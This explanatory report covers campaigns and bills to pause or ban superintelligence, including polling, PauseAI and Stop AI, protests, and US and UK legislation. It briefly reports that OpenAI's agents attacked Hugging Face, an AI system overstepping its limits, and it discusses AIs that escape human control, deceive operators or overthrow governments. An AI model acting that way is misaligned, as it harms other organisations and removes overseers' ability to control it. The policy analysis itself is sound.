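All these polls measure what people think now, when no scientific consensus exists. To find out whether the public would agree to lift a ban, a pollster would have to ask people to imagine that scientists had declared superintelligence safe, and few people can predict how they would react to that.

The institute's own poll gives a rough ceiling on public support. If the 34 per cent who want confirmation of safety all accepted the scientists' word, and everybody in the "ambiguous" and "bought in" groups agreed, support would reach 66 per cent. If a law defined "strong" buy-in as two-thirds, the ban would narrowly remain in place unless some of the undecided, or of the 30 per cent who said "never", changed their position. But one respondent in five trusted nobody for guidance on AI safety. If a fifth of the 34 per cent rejected the scientists' word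 for that reason, the ceiling would drop to about 59 per cent.

A halt alone might not win people over. In Just Capital's survey, 55 per cent said a pause would increase their trust in AI models, but only 17 per cent said it would do so a lot. Of those who said it would make no difference, 43 per cent explained that a pause would not change their distrust of AI.

"Strong" could also refer to how much people care. Only 36 per cent of Verasight's respondents strongly favoured the pause, about half of those who supported it. The institute also did not say which public it meant. Its pollster surveyed Americans, who are about 4 per cent of the world's population, but a superintelligence built in California would affect people in other countries too.

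### Why the institute asks for both

The ban stays in place if either condition is unmet. Requiring scientific consensus prevents public enthusiasm alone from lifting it. By the early 1980s more than twenty American states had legalised laetrile, a supposed cancer remedy made from apricot stones, without good evidence that it worked. An AI company that promised to cure ageing could win over the public much faster than the scientists.

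Requiring public support keeps experts from making the decision for everyone else. Scientists can judge whether a superintelligence would stay under control, but not whether people should accept a world in which one company or government controls it. The institute's introduction to the statement lists human obsolescence and the loss of freedom and dignity among its concerns, and a perfectly obedient system could cause all of them. Lifting the ban would therefore remain a political choice even after scientists had settled the technical question. The EU already treats genetically modified crops this way. Its food safety authority has judged several as safe as ordinary crops, but since 2015 member states have been able to ban farmers from growing them anyway, and more than half have.

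The statement does not specify who would make this political choice, and Americans disagree about who should. In Just Capital's survey, 23 per cent wanted a federal agency like the one that approves medicines to monitor AI safety, 18 per cent an industry coalition and 13 per cent an international board of experts, while 20 per cent were unsure. Balara (2025) reported for Fox News that eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI but were divided over who should regulate it.

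Critics see these conditions as a standing veto. A reader of Mowshowitz's post on the statement asked whether any technology had ever met such criteria, listing fire, the printing press, cars, television and mobile phones among those that had set off moral panics. The reader suspected that the criteria were an excuse to suppress AI more or less forever, or until a secret military project or a Chinese one made the ban pointless.

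Not all the examples are good. Many people worried about mobile phones, but billions bought one, which is strong buy-in by most standards. However, buyers consented individually, after phones were already on sale. The statement requires the public as a whole to consent beforehand, a test that hardly any technology has had to pass. Supporters can reply that hardly any technology threatened to kill everyone if it went wrong. Mowshowitz also doubts that anybody could ever "prove" a superintelligence safe, and would accept a very low risk because never building it has large downsides too. His standard would make the scientific condition easier to meet but would not change the requirement for public support.

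Voters who block a technology can later change their minds and allow it. After a referendum in 1980, Sweden's parliament resolved to close the country's nuclear power stations by 2010, but in 2010 it voted to allow new reactors to replace the old ones. Most of the reactors kept running during those thirty years, so Swedes could see how they performed. People living under a ban on superintelligence would have no such experience to go on.

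The veto would be easier to defend if someone had to review the ban regularly. A law could require a named panel to report every two years on the evidence for safety, and the legislature to vote afterwards on whether to keep the ban. Opponents of the ban would know what they had to show, to whom and by when, but companies would also know when to lobby.

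## Activist groups: temporary pause or permanent abolition

PauseAI and Stop AI, a group from Oakland, California, both fear that AI will kill everyone, and both want governments to act before anyone builds a machine smarter than people. PauseAI wants developers to be able to resume one day if they can do it safely, while Stop AI wants a permanent ban. The groups also disagree about whether protesters should break the law in the meantime.

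### PauseAI and PauseAI US

Joep Meindertsma started PauseAI in 2023 on the chat service Discord, and only a handful of people came to its first protest that May. By early October 2026 it had groups in 17 countries, according to *Pull the plug*, a press report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva. Meindertsma chairs the unpaid board of PauseAI's Dutch foundation, which dates to February 2024 according to the group's *Legal Information*. Maxime Fournes, a former deep learning engineer, runs the organisation.

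PauseAI is a federation whose national chapters plan most of their own work. Chapters must accept a common charter, public positions and code of conduct, and the global office can revoke their licence to use the name. Da Rui and Fournes present these rules as a safeguard, because a fast-growing movement also attracts people who simply dislike technology.

PauseAI's protests are meant to show politicians how many voters care. Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told the group that she agreed with it but needed more public support before she could act. PauseAI therefore gives its supporters a tool that lets them email their representatives in under a minute. Its German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the Bundestag, and its British chapter persuaded 60 policymakers to sign an open letter to Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind.

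PauseAI calls the stop temporary partly because its members want the benefits AI could bring. According to the group, most consider themselves techno-optimists and many work in AI development. PauseAI also has a tactical reason, since Da Rui and Fournes list being seen as Luddites among the things that could ruin the movement, and calling for a permanent ban would make its members much easier to accuse of that.

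PauseAI US is a separate Californian non-profit, registered in January 2024. Its founder, Holly Elmore, combines protests with lobbying and legal action. In her *AMA*, a question session for possible donors, she described work on a ballot measure that would have made AI developers strictly liable, meaning they would pay for harm even if they had not been careless. She also hoped PauseAI US could be a plaintiff in lawsuits against AI companies.

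Elmore wants a pause to allow time for questions that have little to do with safety. She asks how people will keep any power once nobody needs their labour, which jobs humans should keep even if AI could do them, and whether it is ethical to use an AI that may be sentient. She doesn't say which of these questions people must answer before development resumes. If they must answer all of them, her temporary pause could easily continue after the technical safety problem is solved.

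### Stop AI

Stop AI, formed in 2024, demands that governments shut down all work on general-purpose AI, destroy existing models and permanently ban new ones. It counts any model at least as capable as GPT-4 as general-purpose, so its demands would eliminate the chatbots that hundreds of millions of people use.

Stop AI wants governments to first destroy every neural network trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. It expects better algorithms to make that limit obsolete, so it would then lower the limit to 10^12 FLOP, a trillionth of MIRI's cap. Governments would phase out systems above the new limit to avoid a collapse of infrastructure, though Stop AI would accept a collapse if the alternative were extinction.

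The lower limit looks like a mistake. Stop AI compares it with IBM's Watson, which won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 and ran at 80 trillion operations per second. But the limit is a total, not a speed, and Watson could have used it up in an eightieth of a second. Suppose a student trains a small network with a million weights to read handwritten digits, showing it 60,000 examples ten times over. At about six operations per weight for each example, that takes

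10^6 × 6 × 600,000 = 3.6 × 10^12 FLOP

and the student has broken the law. Asked whether it wants to ban all AI, Stop AI answers "not necessarily", but this limit would remove nearly all modern machine learning, including AlphaFold and the programs that read medical scans.

Other demands have nothing to do with extinction. Stop AI would ban all AI-generated text, images, audio and video, and would let members of a profession vote to keep an AI tool out of their work. It also wants a federal agency to protect Americans from AI, staffed only by experts who believe controlling a superintelligence is impossible. Because anyone who came to believe it was possible would no longer qualify to work there, the agency could never find that the ban had served its purpose.

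Some members want a narrower ban than the proposal's. Wynd Kaufmyn, a retired teacher and one of the group's lead organisers, wants a permanent global ban on research aimed at superintelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *69-Year-Old AI Protester Jailed After Blocking OpenAI HQ*. Someone who likes ChatGPT could support her ban but could hardly support the proposal's.

### Jobs, land and faith

People who oppose AI on labour, environmental or religious grounds have mostly asked for something short of abolition. *Overview of recent international demonstrations against AI* describes protests by chapters of the Sunrise Movement, an American climate group, against job losses and the energy that data centres use. No Azure for Apartheid wants Microsoft to stop supplying the Israeli military. In Scotland, where developers plan at least 21 data centres, a century-old conservation charity's list of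 supporters grew from 400 to 4,000. Local campaigns like these can stop individual data centres, but they would slow frontier AI only if they succeeded in so many places that companies ran out of sites.

In March 2026, unions, faith groups, progressives and Steve Bannon issued a declaration of 34 principles, according to Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026). They want humans to stay in charge and companies to answer for harm, but unlike abolitionists, they also praise AI's potential to help humanity flourish.

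Pull the Plug, a British group launched in January 2026, has a less radical programme than its name suggests. Its stated aim, reproduced in Extinction Rebellion UK's *March Against the Machines* (2026), is to give ordinary people "a real say" in how AI is used. According to Real Media's *Pull the Plug*, the coalition around the group wants citizens' assemblies to decide this. An assembly might vote for abolition, or it might vote to keep AI and make it cheaper to use.

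Humans in Control (2026), an American group that hopes to make AI an issue in the 2028 election, wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control. MIRI's supporters have planned a march in Washington for a treaty against superintelligence.

| Group | What it would stop | When work could resume |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Training of the largest general models | When they are safe and under democratic control, if ever |
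| PauseAI US | Frontier development, by treaty | Left open |
| Humans in Control | AI that people cannot control | When they can control it |
| Pull the Plug | Whatever citizens decide | Whenever citizens decide |
| Stop AI | All general models from GPT-4's level up, including existing ones | Never |

### The argument for never building it

Stop AI's case against AGI, spread over several pages of its proposal, comes down to five steps:

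1. An AI that is better than people at AI research could improve itself and quickly become a superintelligence.
2. Nobody could turn a superintelligence off.
3. It might at some point want something that leads to human extinction, as people have caused the extinction of less intelligent species.
4. No experiment can show that it will never want such a thing.
5. Nobody should build a thing that could kill everyone without proof that it will stay safe forever.

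Therefore, people should never build it.

Stop AI is right that no experiment can show this, but regulators don't usually ask for such proof, as Dean Ball said of aircraft. They can accept a small risk because a plane crash leaves most of humanity alive. So the argument depends almost entirely on the demand for proof in its last step.

Stop AI calls AI safety "an illusion", but its argument shows at most that nobody could be certain of having controlled a superintelligence, not that control is impossible. A team might build one that stays harmless for a million years without ever being able to prove that it would.

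Some people who believe that control is impossible cite Rice's theorem, a 1953 result which implies that no procedure can correctly determine, for every computer program, whether it will misbehave. But the theorem concerns all possible programs, and a developer needs to know about only one. The difficulty of proving anything about today's models is a reason to doubt that anybody could control a superintelligence built from them, but not a reason to think that nobody could ever build a different kind that can be controlled.

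Yudkowsky and Soares limit their prediction of extinction in *March to Stop Superintelligence*, on their book's website, to systems built with "anything remotely like current techniques" and the present understanding of AI. This is an excellent reason to stop now, but it gives no particular support to a permanent ban.

Stop AI could make a better argument from its word "forever". Suppose a superintelligence has a constant chance q of turning against people each year. The chance that humanity survives n years is then

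(1 − q)^n

which shrinks towards zero however small q is. If q is one in a thousand, the chance of surviving falls to a half after about 690 years. A risk that looks acceptable for a decade is almost certain to kill everyone in the end.

That argument needs the risk to stay constant. If it fell by 1 per cent a year, perhaps because people and their machines got better at spotting trouble, the yearly risks would add up to no more than

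0.001 / 0.01 = 0.1

and humanity would have about a 90 per cent chance of surviving indefinitely. A one in ten chance of extinction is still appalling, but an argument about odds leaves room for a day when they are good enough, and Stop AI leaves none.

The same calculation applies to the ban. If there were a 1 per cent chance each year that somebody would evade it, the chance that it still held would fall to half after 69 years. Yudkowsky and Soares doubt for similar reasons that a permanent ban is possible. An abolitionist can reasonably reply that a ban lasting 69 years would be worthwhile.

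### Objections that survive perfect control

Stop AI also has reasons that do not depend on the control problem. It believes that human thought "should always remain at the forefront of intelligence". It expects AGI to take most jobs, leave people who enjoyed their work without a purpose, and give somebody the power to end democracy permanently. An AI that perfectly obeyed its owner could still do all of this. The moral case for abolition therefore does not require the claim that control is impossible, and it would be sounder without it.

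However, most of these reasons support a ban that could be lifted. The public could consent to AGI, which would answer the objection that a few companies are building it without anyone's consent. A treaty might reduce the concentration of power by spreading it more widely. The harm from mass unemployment depends on who receives the wealth the machines create, though money would not restore a lost sense of purpose.

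The belief that humans should always be the most intelligent beings supports a permanent ban by itself, because it is a value that no discovery about AI could refute. But people in 2200 might not share it, and a ban meant to last forever would make that choice for them. Stop AI could reply that building a superintelligence would also make the choice for them, and that only a ban can be undone.

### Does "pause" give the argument away?

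In Stop AI's view, PauseAI concedes the main point by demanding a pause until AI is safe, because that demand implies that a safe superintelligence would be acceptable. The only remaining argument is then about evidence, and companies have the money and staff to win it. Stop AI also objects that the word "pause" encourages investors to keep data centres ready for development to resume.

PauseAI can reply that its proposed pause would never end if control proves impossible, so in that case the two demands would have the same effect on the models the pause covers. They would differ only if Stop AI is wrong that control is impossible, and PauseAI would then say that a permanent ban is a mistake.

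This is a good reply as long as the people running the pause never approve a dangerous system by accident. If they might, a permanent ban is safer, because it gives nobody the power to approve one. But a later legislature can repeal a permanent ban as easily as it can end a pause.

PauseAI's demand also has broader potential support than abolition. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, slightly fewer Americans wanted superhuman AI never to exist than would allow it once people could control it. A campaign for a pause can appeal to both groups, whereas a campaign for abolition loses the second. Stop AI cites a 2023 poll in which 63 per cent said that regulators should actively prevent superintelligence, but the respondents weren't asked about destroying GPT-4.

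### The hunger strikes

In September 2025, three men began hunger strikes outside AI companies. Guido Reichstadter, a co-founder of Stop AI, was outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco. Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet were outside Google DeepMind in London (Murrell, 2025, *Hey, No Gain without Pain. Very Googley*). Reichstadter was already facing trial for chaining OpenAI's doors, according to Gadget Review's *Protesters Target Anthropic and Google DeepMind*.

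Reichstadter called on Anthropic to stop immediately and to help repair the harm it had done. Trazzi asked only that Hassabis state publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if the other major companies agreed to do the same.

Neither Reichstadter nor Trazzi demanded permanent abolition, although Reichstadter's group exists to achieve it. A hunger striker outside a company needs a demand that its chief executive can grant, and no chief executive can abolish a technology. Trazzi's demand was the easier to grant, since DeepMind would not have to stop anything until its rivals agreed. Hassabis came close to granting it in early 2026, when he said that he supported a pause in principle, but Google kept releasing models.

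Trazzi later organised a march called Stop the AI Race on 17 September 2026. Dozens of people walked from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then to City Hall, according to Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026). They wanted a treaty to limit what advanced AI can do, and a pause until there were stronger safeguards and international rules. They also asked the companies' employees to resign and the city to declare a local state of emergency.

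### Blockades and violence

Stop AI models itself on Just Stop Oil, the British group that blocked roads. Its proposal relies on the political scientist Erica Chenoweth's finding that peaceful movements nearly always succeed if they draw in 3.5 per cent of the population, which in the United States would be about 12 million people. About 20 people came to a press conference Stop AI held at San Francisco's City Hall in June 2026, according to Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman*.

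The proposal also includes a much quicker plan, in which a small group could "very easily" stop AGI by repeatedly barricading offices and data centres. A Stop AI organiser was more modest in *Why Stop AI is barricading OpenAI* (2024), which announced a sit-in that October. The organiser thought a small group could be a nuisance to OpenAI and draw attention, but that stopping AI would take many communities acting together. The organiser is surely right that a small group isn't enough, since a company with barricaded offices can tell its staff to work from home.

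On 22 February 2025 members chained and padlocked OpenAI's front door and sat down outside. A jury convicted Kaufmyn of four misdemeanours, but the judge dismissed one, interfering with a business, on free speech grounds. Her lawyers had argued necessity, meaning that she broke the law to prevent a greater harm. Stuart Russell testified for her, but the jury rejected the argument, according to NDTV's *First AI Protester Sent To Jail*. In August 2026 she served seven days, apparently the first jail term for a protest against AI. That month police also removed 13 students who had occupied OpenAI's Washington office for two hours, Wilkins (2026) reported in *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office*.

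Fournes calls direct action "extremely counterproductive" because it lets the companies describe their opponents as criminals. PauseAI UK nevertheless organised the London march of February 2026 with Pull the Plug, whose members take direct action by interrupting industry dinners and conferences.

Both PauseAI and Stop AI forbid violence, and Stop AI enforced its rule by expelling one of its founders, Sam Kirchner. Late in 2025 he allegedly punched another leader during a dispute about the organisation and then disappeared, according to the encyclopedia article *Stop AI*. OpenAI and the police feared he might attack the company, which locked down its San Francisco offices.

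In April 2026 somebody threw a petrol bomb at Sam Altman's house, and somebody else fired shots into the home of an Indianapolis politician over plans for data centres. Fortune's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026) reported that both groups faced questions after the attack on Altman. One critic told the magazine that apocalyptic talk can radicalise anxious young followers even if nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism, warned against confusing people who want to destroy technology by force with those who want a pause or regulation, but he expects more violence if governments ignore the demand for accountability.

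Stop AI promises in its proposal to condemn anyone who turns violent. PauseAI's rule is to publicly dissociate itself from anyone who advocates violence and to refuse alliances with them. Stop AI argues mainly that violence doesn't work, citing Chenoweth's finding that peaceful movements are about twice as effective as violent ones. That argument may not restrain someone who believes everyone will die within a year or two and sees the peaceful movement failing. PauseAI also tries to make the ethical case against violence, which doesn't depend on how the campaign is going.

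### Members and money late in 2026

The summer's incidents brought in far more people than the groups had recruited on their own. PauseAI's volunteer sign-ups doubled to about 100 a week after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and reached 681 in the week that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. In October, protesters nationwide used the slogan "Freeze AI Now", and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the protest outside OpenAI. Yeni Şafak's *London protesters demand pause on advanced AI* reported that hundreds of people marched through London with PauseAI UK in November. One marcher asked for an immediate moratorium on training larger systems until people can do it safely, which is PauseAI's position almost word for word.

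Signing up involves much less commitment than becoming a member. PauseAI's French chapter, the first to support itself, had just over a hundred paying members in mid-year. Pull the Plug had about 300 members in October and an anonymous backer who works in the AI industry.

PauseAI had spent less than $600,000 since 2023, or roughly $200,000 a year. In June da Rui and Fournes said that it needed $300,000 a year just to survive and would run out of money in October. PauseAI UK had funding from the global organisation only until the middle of the year, according to *One year of PauseAI UK*. Elmore's appeal for PauseAI US had budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries alone.

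## Bills to stop AI in the United States and the United Kingdom

Unlike protesters, legislators who want to freeze advanced AI have to define it in terms a court could apply. Members of Congress and the British Parliament have tried to do this in four bills, none of which has become law. Two would ban superintelligence, one would stop the construction of data centres, and one would make developers hand over their models for testing.

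Perrigo (2026) reported on both bills for TIME in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, drafted the British bill and advised on the American one, according to a Turkish report by Mynet, *Yapay zekâda işler ciddileşti! “Çernobil boyutunda felaket” uyarısı geldi*.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. It would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence, and would ban developing "advanced AI" until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. The pause would cover fine-tuning and release as well as training, so it would stop companies from improving and selling models they had already built, which the 2023 letter would have allowed.

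The sponsors said they were holding companies to their own promises. Sen. Bernie Sanders' office said in its press release *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that Meta had said it would "stop development" of systems it could not operate safely, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar commitments. It said none of them had taken meaningful steps to keep these commitments, which was a little unfair to OpenAI, since it had paused some of its reinforcement learning in August.

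The sponsors' published summaries do not state how advanced a system must be for the pause to cover it. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs. The summaries also leave unclear whether a company's staff could keep using a finished model during the pause. If so, they could use it to work on designs for its successor, to be ready when the pause ended.

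### A definition that changed in three weeks

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, defined superintelligence as a system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. By 23 September the sponsors required a system to exceed human performance "across most domains", according to their press release, which the Orlando Advocate reposted. Under either version, a system also counts if it could disempower humanity, for example by overthrowing the US government.

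The change from "match" to "exceed" determines whether the permanent ban covers AGI. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). If it does qualify, the first definition would have banned it permanently. Under the second, a system that matches people at everything without exceeding them at anything is not superintelligence, though the pause would presumably still cover it.

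The sponsors also dropped two phrases from their published definition, the one about easy modification and one about "undermining" the government. The table shows how the two versions might apply to five systems.

| System | Superintelligence on 3 September? | Superintelligence on 23 September? |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | No | No |
| A chatbot that matches an average adult at many office tasks | Yes, if "human" means an average person | No |
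| GPT-6 Astra, if it is AGI | Yes | Only if it beats people in most domains |
| A model that needs a little cheap fine-tuning to beat people in most domains | Yes | Unclear |
| A swarm of agents that could disable federal computers for weeks | Probably, as undermining the government | Only if it could overthrow the government |

The later wording is better on the whole, because few people would call a competent office chatbot a superintelligence. But the phrase about modification was worth keeping. Without it, a developer could publish the weights of a model just short of superintelligence, and somebody else could modify it into one.

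Neither version specifies which humans a system must match or exceed. A model that outperforms an average adult in most domains may still perform worse than a specialist in each of them, so two courts applying the same wording could disagree about whether the model qualifies.

The bill's separate list of banned characteristics may affect existing models more than either definition. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), the bill would ban systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". These include the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, and to modify the system's own functions. Any modern chatbot can write a convincing lie on request. Unless the department interpreted "deceive" narrowly, for example as a model misleading its own operators, the list would cover systems far short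 of superintelligence.

### A pause that ends when the rules exist

The pause would last until the new department was running and had set clear rules and a process for reviewing models. It could end without anyone showing that advanced AI was safe, whereas PauseAI demands that training stay forbidden until a developer can guarantee its system's safety.

Much would therefore depend on who wrote the rules. Sanders wants the country's most knowledgeable scientists to develop them, but an advisory board of scientists can only make recommendations. The president would nominate the head of a cabinet department, and President Trump told the United Nations that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". A secretary who agreed with him could end the pause within months by publishing a few undemanding rules, while one who wanted the pause to continue could publish none. No company could gain an exemption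 by proving that its model was safe.

Even a willing government would need time to set up an agency and write rules. The Department of Homeland Security opened about two months after Congress created it in November 2002, but it was taking over agencies that already existed. Federal agencies often need a year or more to write a major rule. A pause of one to two years seems a reasonable guess, which is longer than the 2023 letter's six months and far shorter than the decades MIRI has in mind.

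After the pause, safety rules would require companies to submit plans to the department before developing a model and to get its final approval before releasing the model to the public. The department could prevent a dangerous model from being developed only if it had the power to reject these plans. Otherwise, it could not block the model until release, when the company's staff might have been using it for months.

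The bill's ban on superintelligence has no end, unlike the prohibition in the October 2025 statement. Some of the bill's supporters may want a shorter ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was not speaking for his employer, said a ban would be a positive change "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but scientists who found a safe method would have no procedure for requesting repeal.

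### Prison, dissolution and treaties

People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* explains that a court action would force the company to dissolve, cancel its charter and permanently stop doing business. The department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

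The penalties would apply to attempts as well as completed violations. This is essential for a ban on superintelligence, because once someone had built it, there might be no courts left to prosecute them. Dissolution is harder to use, because if one laboratory at Google broke the pause, a government might hesitate to dissolve a company that employs well over a hundred thousand people and runs much of the country's email. The summaries include no smaller penalty for companies, and a fine that prosecutors were willing to seek might deter companies more than a punishment nobody expected them to use.

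The bill would also make it US policy to seek a worldwide ban through international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls, but the pause would not depend on them. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the industry, object to a compulsory American pause without an agreement with other countries. Sanders responded by citing Ronald Reagan's nuclear treaty with Mikhail Gorbachev. That example supports the bill's treaty provisions better than its pause, because the 1987 treaty required both countries to destroy missiles and the United States did not go first.

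### Stopping the data centres

Sanders had already introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), S. 4214, on 25 March 2026, after announcing the plan with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez. The bill would ban building new AI data centres and upgrading existing ones, and would halt work on unfinished sites. Its findings quote both the 2023 letter and the 2025 statement, but neither had asked for these restrictions.

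A site would count as an AI data centre if its owner used it to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill does not define. It would also count, whatever the owner used it for, if it met two conditions:

- it could draw more than 20 megawatts
- it could deliver at least 20 kilowatts to a single rack of servers, or it cooled its hardware with liquid

The equipment test is useful because inspectors can apply it without knowing what the computers are running. Two ordinary eight-chip H100 servers in one rack need about 20 kilowatts, and few other kinds of computing need that much power per rack. But the test would also cover some large supercomputers built for climate or nuclear research, so their owners could not upgrade them either.

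Under the moratorium, anyone could still train a model, and companies could keep using every data centre they had finished. Better algorithms would also keep getting more out of the same chips. The freeze on construction would slow growth more the longer it lasted, but the most capable models would stay in use and under development.

The conditions for ending the moratorium have more to do with economics than with superintelligence. Congress would have to pass laws that ensure three things:

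- federal officials review and approve AI products as safe and effective before release
- workers share in the gains from AI, and policies prevent it from displacing them
- new data centres do not raise electricity bills or worsen climate change, receive no subsidies, create union jobs, and have the consent of the communities around them

One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Even if Congress passed Sanders's September bill, the moratorium would continue, because the bill would cover most of the first item and none of the other two. But no Congress can bind a later one, so a single sentence in a future law could lift the moratorium with none of the conditions met. The conditions are therefore more a statement of what Sanders wants in return for data centres than a legal barrier.

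The bill specifies no fine or prison term for a company that builds anyway. The energy secretary could inspect sites, issue subpoenas and make future permits depend on compliance.

The export controls are the most drastic part of Sanders's bill. From the day it became law, the commerce secretary would have to prohibit exports of computing hardware for AI data centres to any country without comparable laws. Probably no country has such laws, and the bill would not require the United States to have them either. American companies could therefore sell AI chips almost nowhere abroad, and their customers at home could not build or upgrade the data centres to put them in. While that lasted, the bill would limit the world's supply of new AI hardware more than its title suggests.

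### Testing without a stop

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a much weaker restriction in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, which Hawley introduced on 29 September 2025. Within 90 days, the Department of Energy would set up a programme to test advanced AI systems. The programme would cover systems based on the computation used to train them, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, so a developer would know before a training run whether it had to take part.

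Developers would have to hand over their code, training data and weights if the energy secretary asked for them. Nobody could release a covered system without taking part, and anyone who broke the rules would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit.

However, the senators set no pass mark. A developer could lose the right to release a model by refusing a test. If it took the test, the department would give it a formal report on the risks found, and it could then release the model whatever the report contained. "Release" means giving access to people outside the company, so a developer could use a model in-house without permission.

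Hawley and Blumenthal's bill defines superintelligence but does not prohibit it. Officials would assess whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or escape human control, and propose ways for the government to respond, including nationalisation. Within 360 days, the secretary would also have to recommend permanent federal oversight, which could include licences.

The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. This is the only one of the four bills with an expiry date, and the date does not depend on whether the danger has passed. Seven years is long enough for Congress to use the evidence, but if Congress did nothing, the testing would end. If the senators' purpose is to collect evidence for a decision about stopping, requiring Congress to vote on the secretary's recommendations would serve it better than an expiry date.

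### The British bill

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, introduced the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill in the House of Commons on 8 September 2026. ControlAI had written it with help from Daniel Greenberg, a parliamentary lawyer, according to ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill*. The details below come from the draft text, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*.

ControlAI defines superintelligence as an AI system that could seriously damage the United Kingdom's security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition does not compare the system to human intelligence. A system that solved every open problem in mathematics would be legal if it could do none of this, while one that was weak in most areas but very good at hacking might be illegal.

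The draft would ban a system because of what it can do, even if its owner controlled it perfectly. This is stricter than the definition in Miotti's articles, which covers only systems that nobody can control. The ban would also bind the Crown, so the Ministry of Defence could not build such a system either. An AI weapon able to defeat a foreign army could probably defeat the British one too, so the ban might rule out some of the defence work that Miotti wants to allow.

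ControlAI would also regulate what it calls precursors, the things a developer would need or would see on the way to superintelligence. The home secretary would have to monitor computing power, the main "precursor resource", by having large suppliers record who used it, how much and for what. The draft puts no cap on it. Four abilities would count as "precursor skills":

- breaking into computer systems
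- manipulating people into serious harm
- obtaining money
- developing weapons or other high-risk technology

An AI system would have one of these skills only if it could use the skill independently, with no more than token human involvement.

The draft would make it a crime to develop a superintelligence deliberately or with reckless disregard for the risk. A court would presume that the risk was substantial if the developer's work had materially improved one of the four skills. It could compare how well a model hacked before and after training, instead of forecasting whether a project might produce superintelligence. The prosecution would still have to show that the developer had not taken proper care, but proof that the developer broke the home secretary's safety rules would normally be enough.

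Those rules would affect much of ordinary AI development. Developers would have to filter their training data, avoid rewarding the four skills in training, and manage any other ability likely to strengthen them. Programming ability helps with hacking, so every company that makes a coding assistant would have to show that it was managing that ability. The home secretary would have to keep the burden proportionate to the risk, publish the reasoning behind the rules, and review that reasoning at least every six months.

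The draft also bans automated AI research, meaning research in which an AI system shapes the agenda, designs or methods without a person specifying or approving them before each important stage. Like Bengio's proposed ban, this would probably let a company comply by having an employee approve the AI's plans without scrutiny. ControlAI ruled this out for the four skills, where "nominal or perfunctory" human involvement does not count, but did not repeat those words in the definition of automated research. Adding them would be a simple improvement.

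An individual who developed a superintelligence or carried out automated AI research could go to prison for life. A company could face a fine of up to 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover or £18 million, whichever was greater, plus a further fine for each day it continued. Courts would also confiscate and normally destroy the weights, data, code and hardware. These fines seem easier to use than dissolution, because a judge can set the amount to fit the offence.

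The home secretary could also halt work without a trial. A suspension notice would stop an activity that risked contributing to superintelligence if the home secretary believed it was breaking the law or likely to. An emergency direction could stop a developer that had broken no law, if one of its systems was approaching a dangerous level in one of the four skills. The direction would last up to six months, and the home secretary could renew it only after reviewing it and giving Parliament reasons. Work would then resume unless the government justified a further stop, whereas under the American pause it would stay forbidden until the government acted.

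Work done entirely abroad would stay legal, so Google DeepMind, which is headquartered in London, could move the prohibited work to California. ControlAI proposes to address this through a treaty. The government would have a legal duty to seek a worldwide prohibition and to hold two ministerial meetings a year on the subject.

Sobel used a different definition in his proposed amendment to let the government shut down data centres in an emergency. There he defined superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability", according to ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment*. An obedient system would probably fall outside that definition, because it would not escape oversight. Had Parliament passed both measures, the same system could have counted as a superintelligence under only one of them.

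### Where the bills stand

| Bill | What it would stop | Penalty | What would end the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (US) | Superintelligence, and for a time advanced AI | Up to 20 years in prison, or dissolution | For advanced AI, the new department's rules; for superintelligence, nothing |
| Data Center Moratorium Act (US) | Building and upgrading AI data centres | None stated | A law that meets the conditions and ends it expressly |
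| Risk Evaluation Act (US) | Release of a covered model by a developer that refuses testing | At least $1 million a day | The developer's cooperation, or expiry after seven years |
| Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill (UK) | Superintelligence and automated AI research | Up to life in prison, or 10 per cent of turnover | Nothing, though emergency directions lapse after six months |

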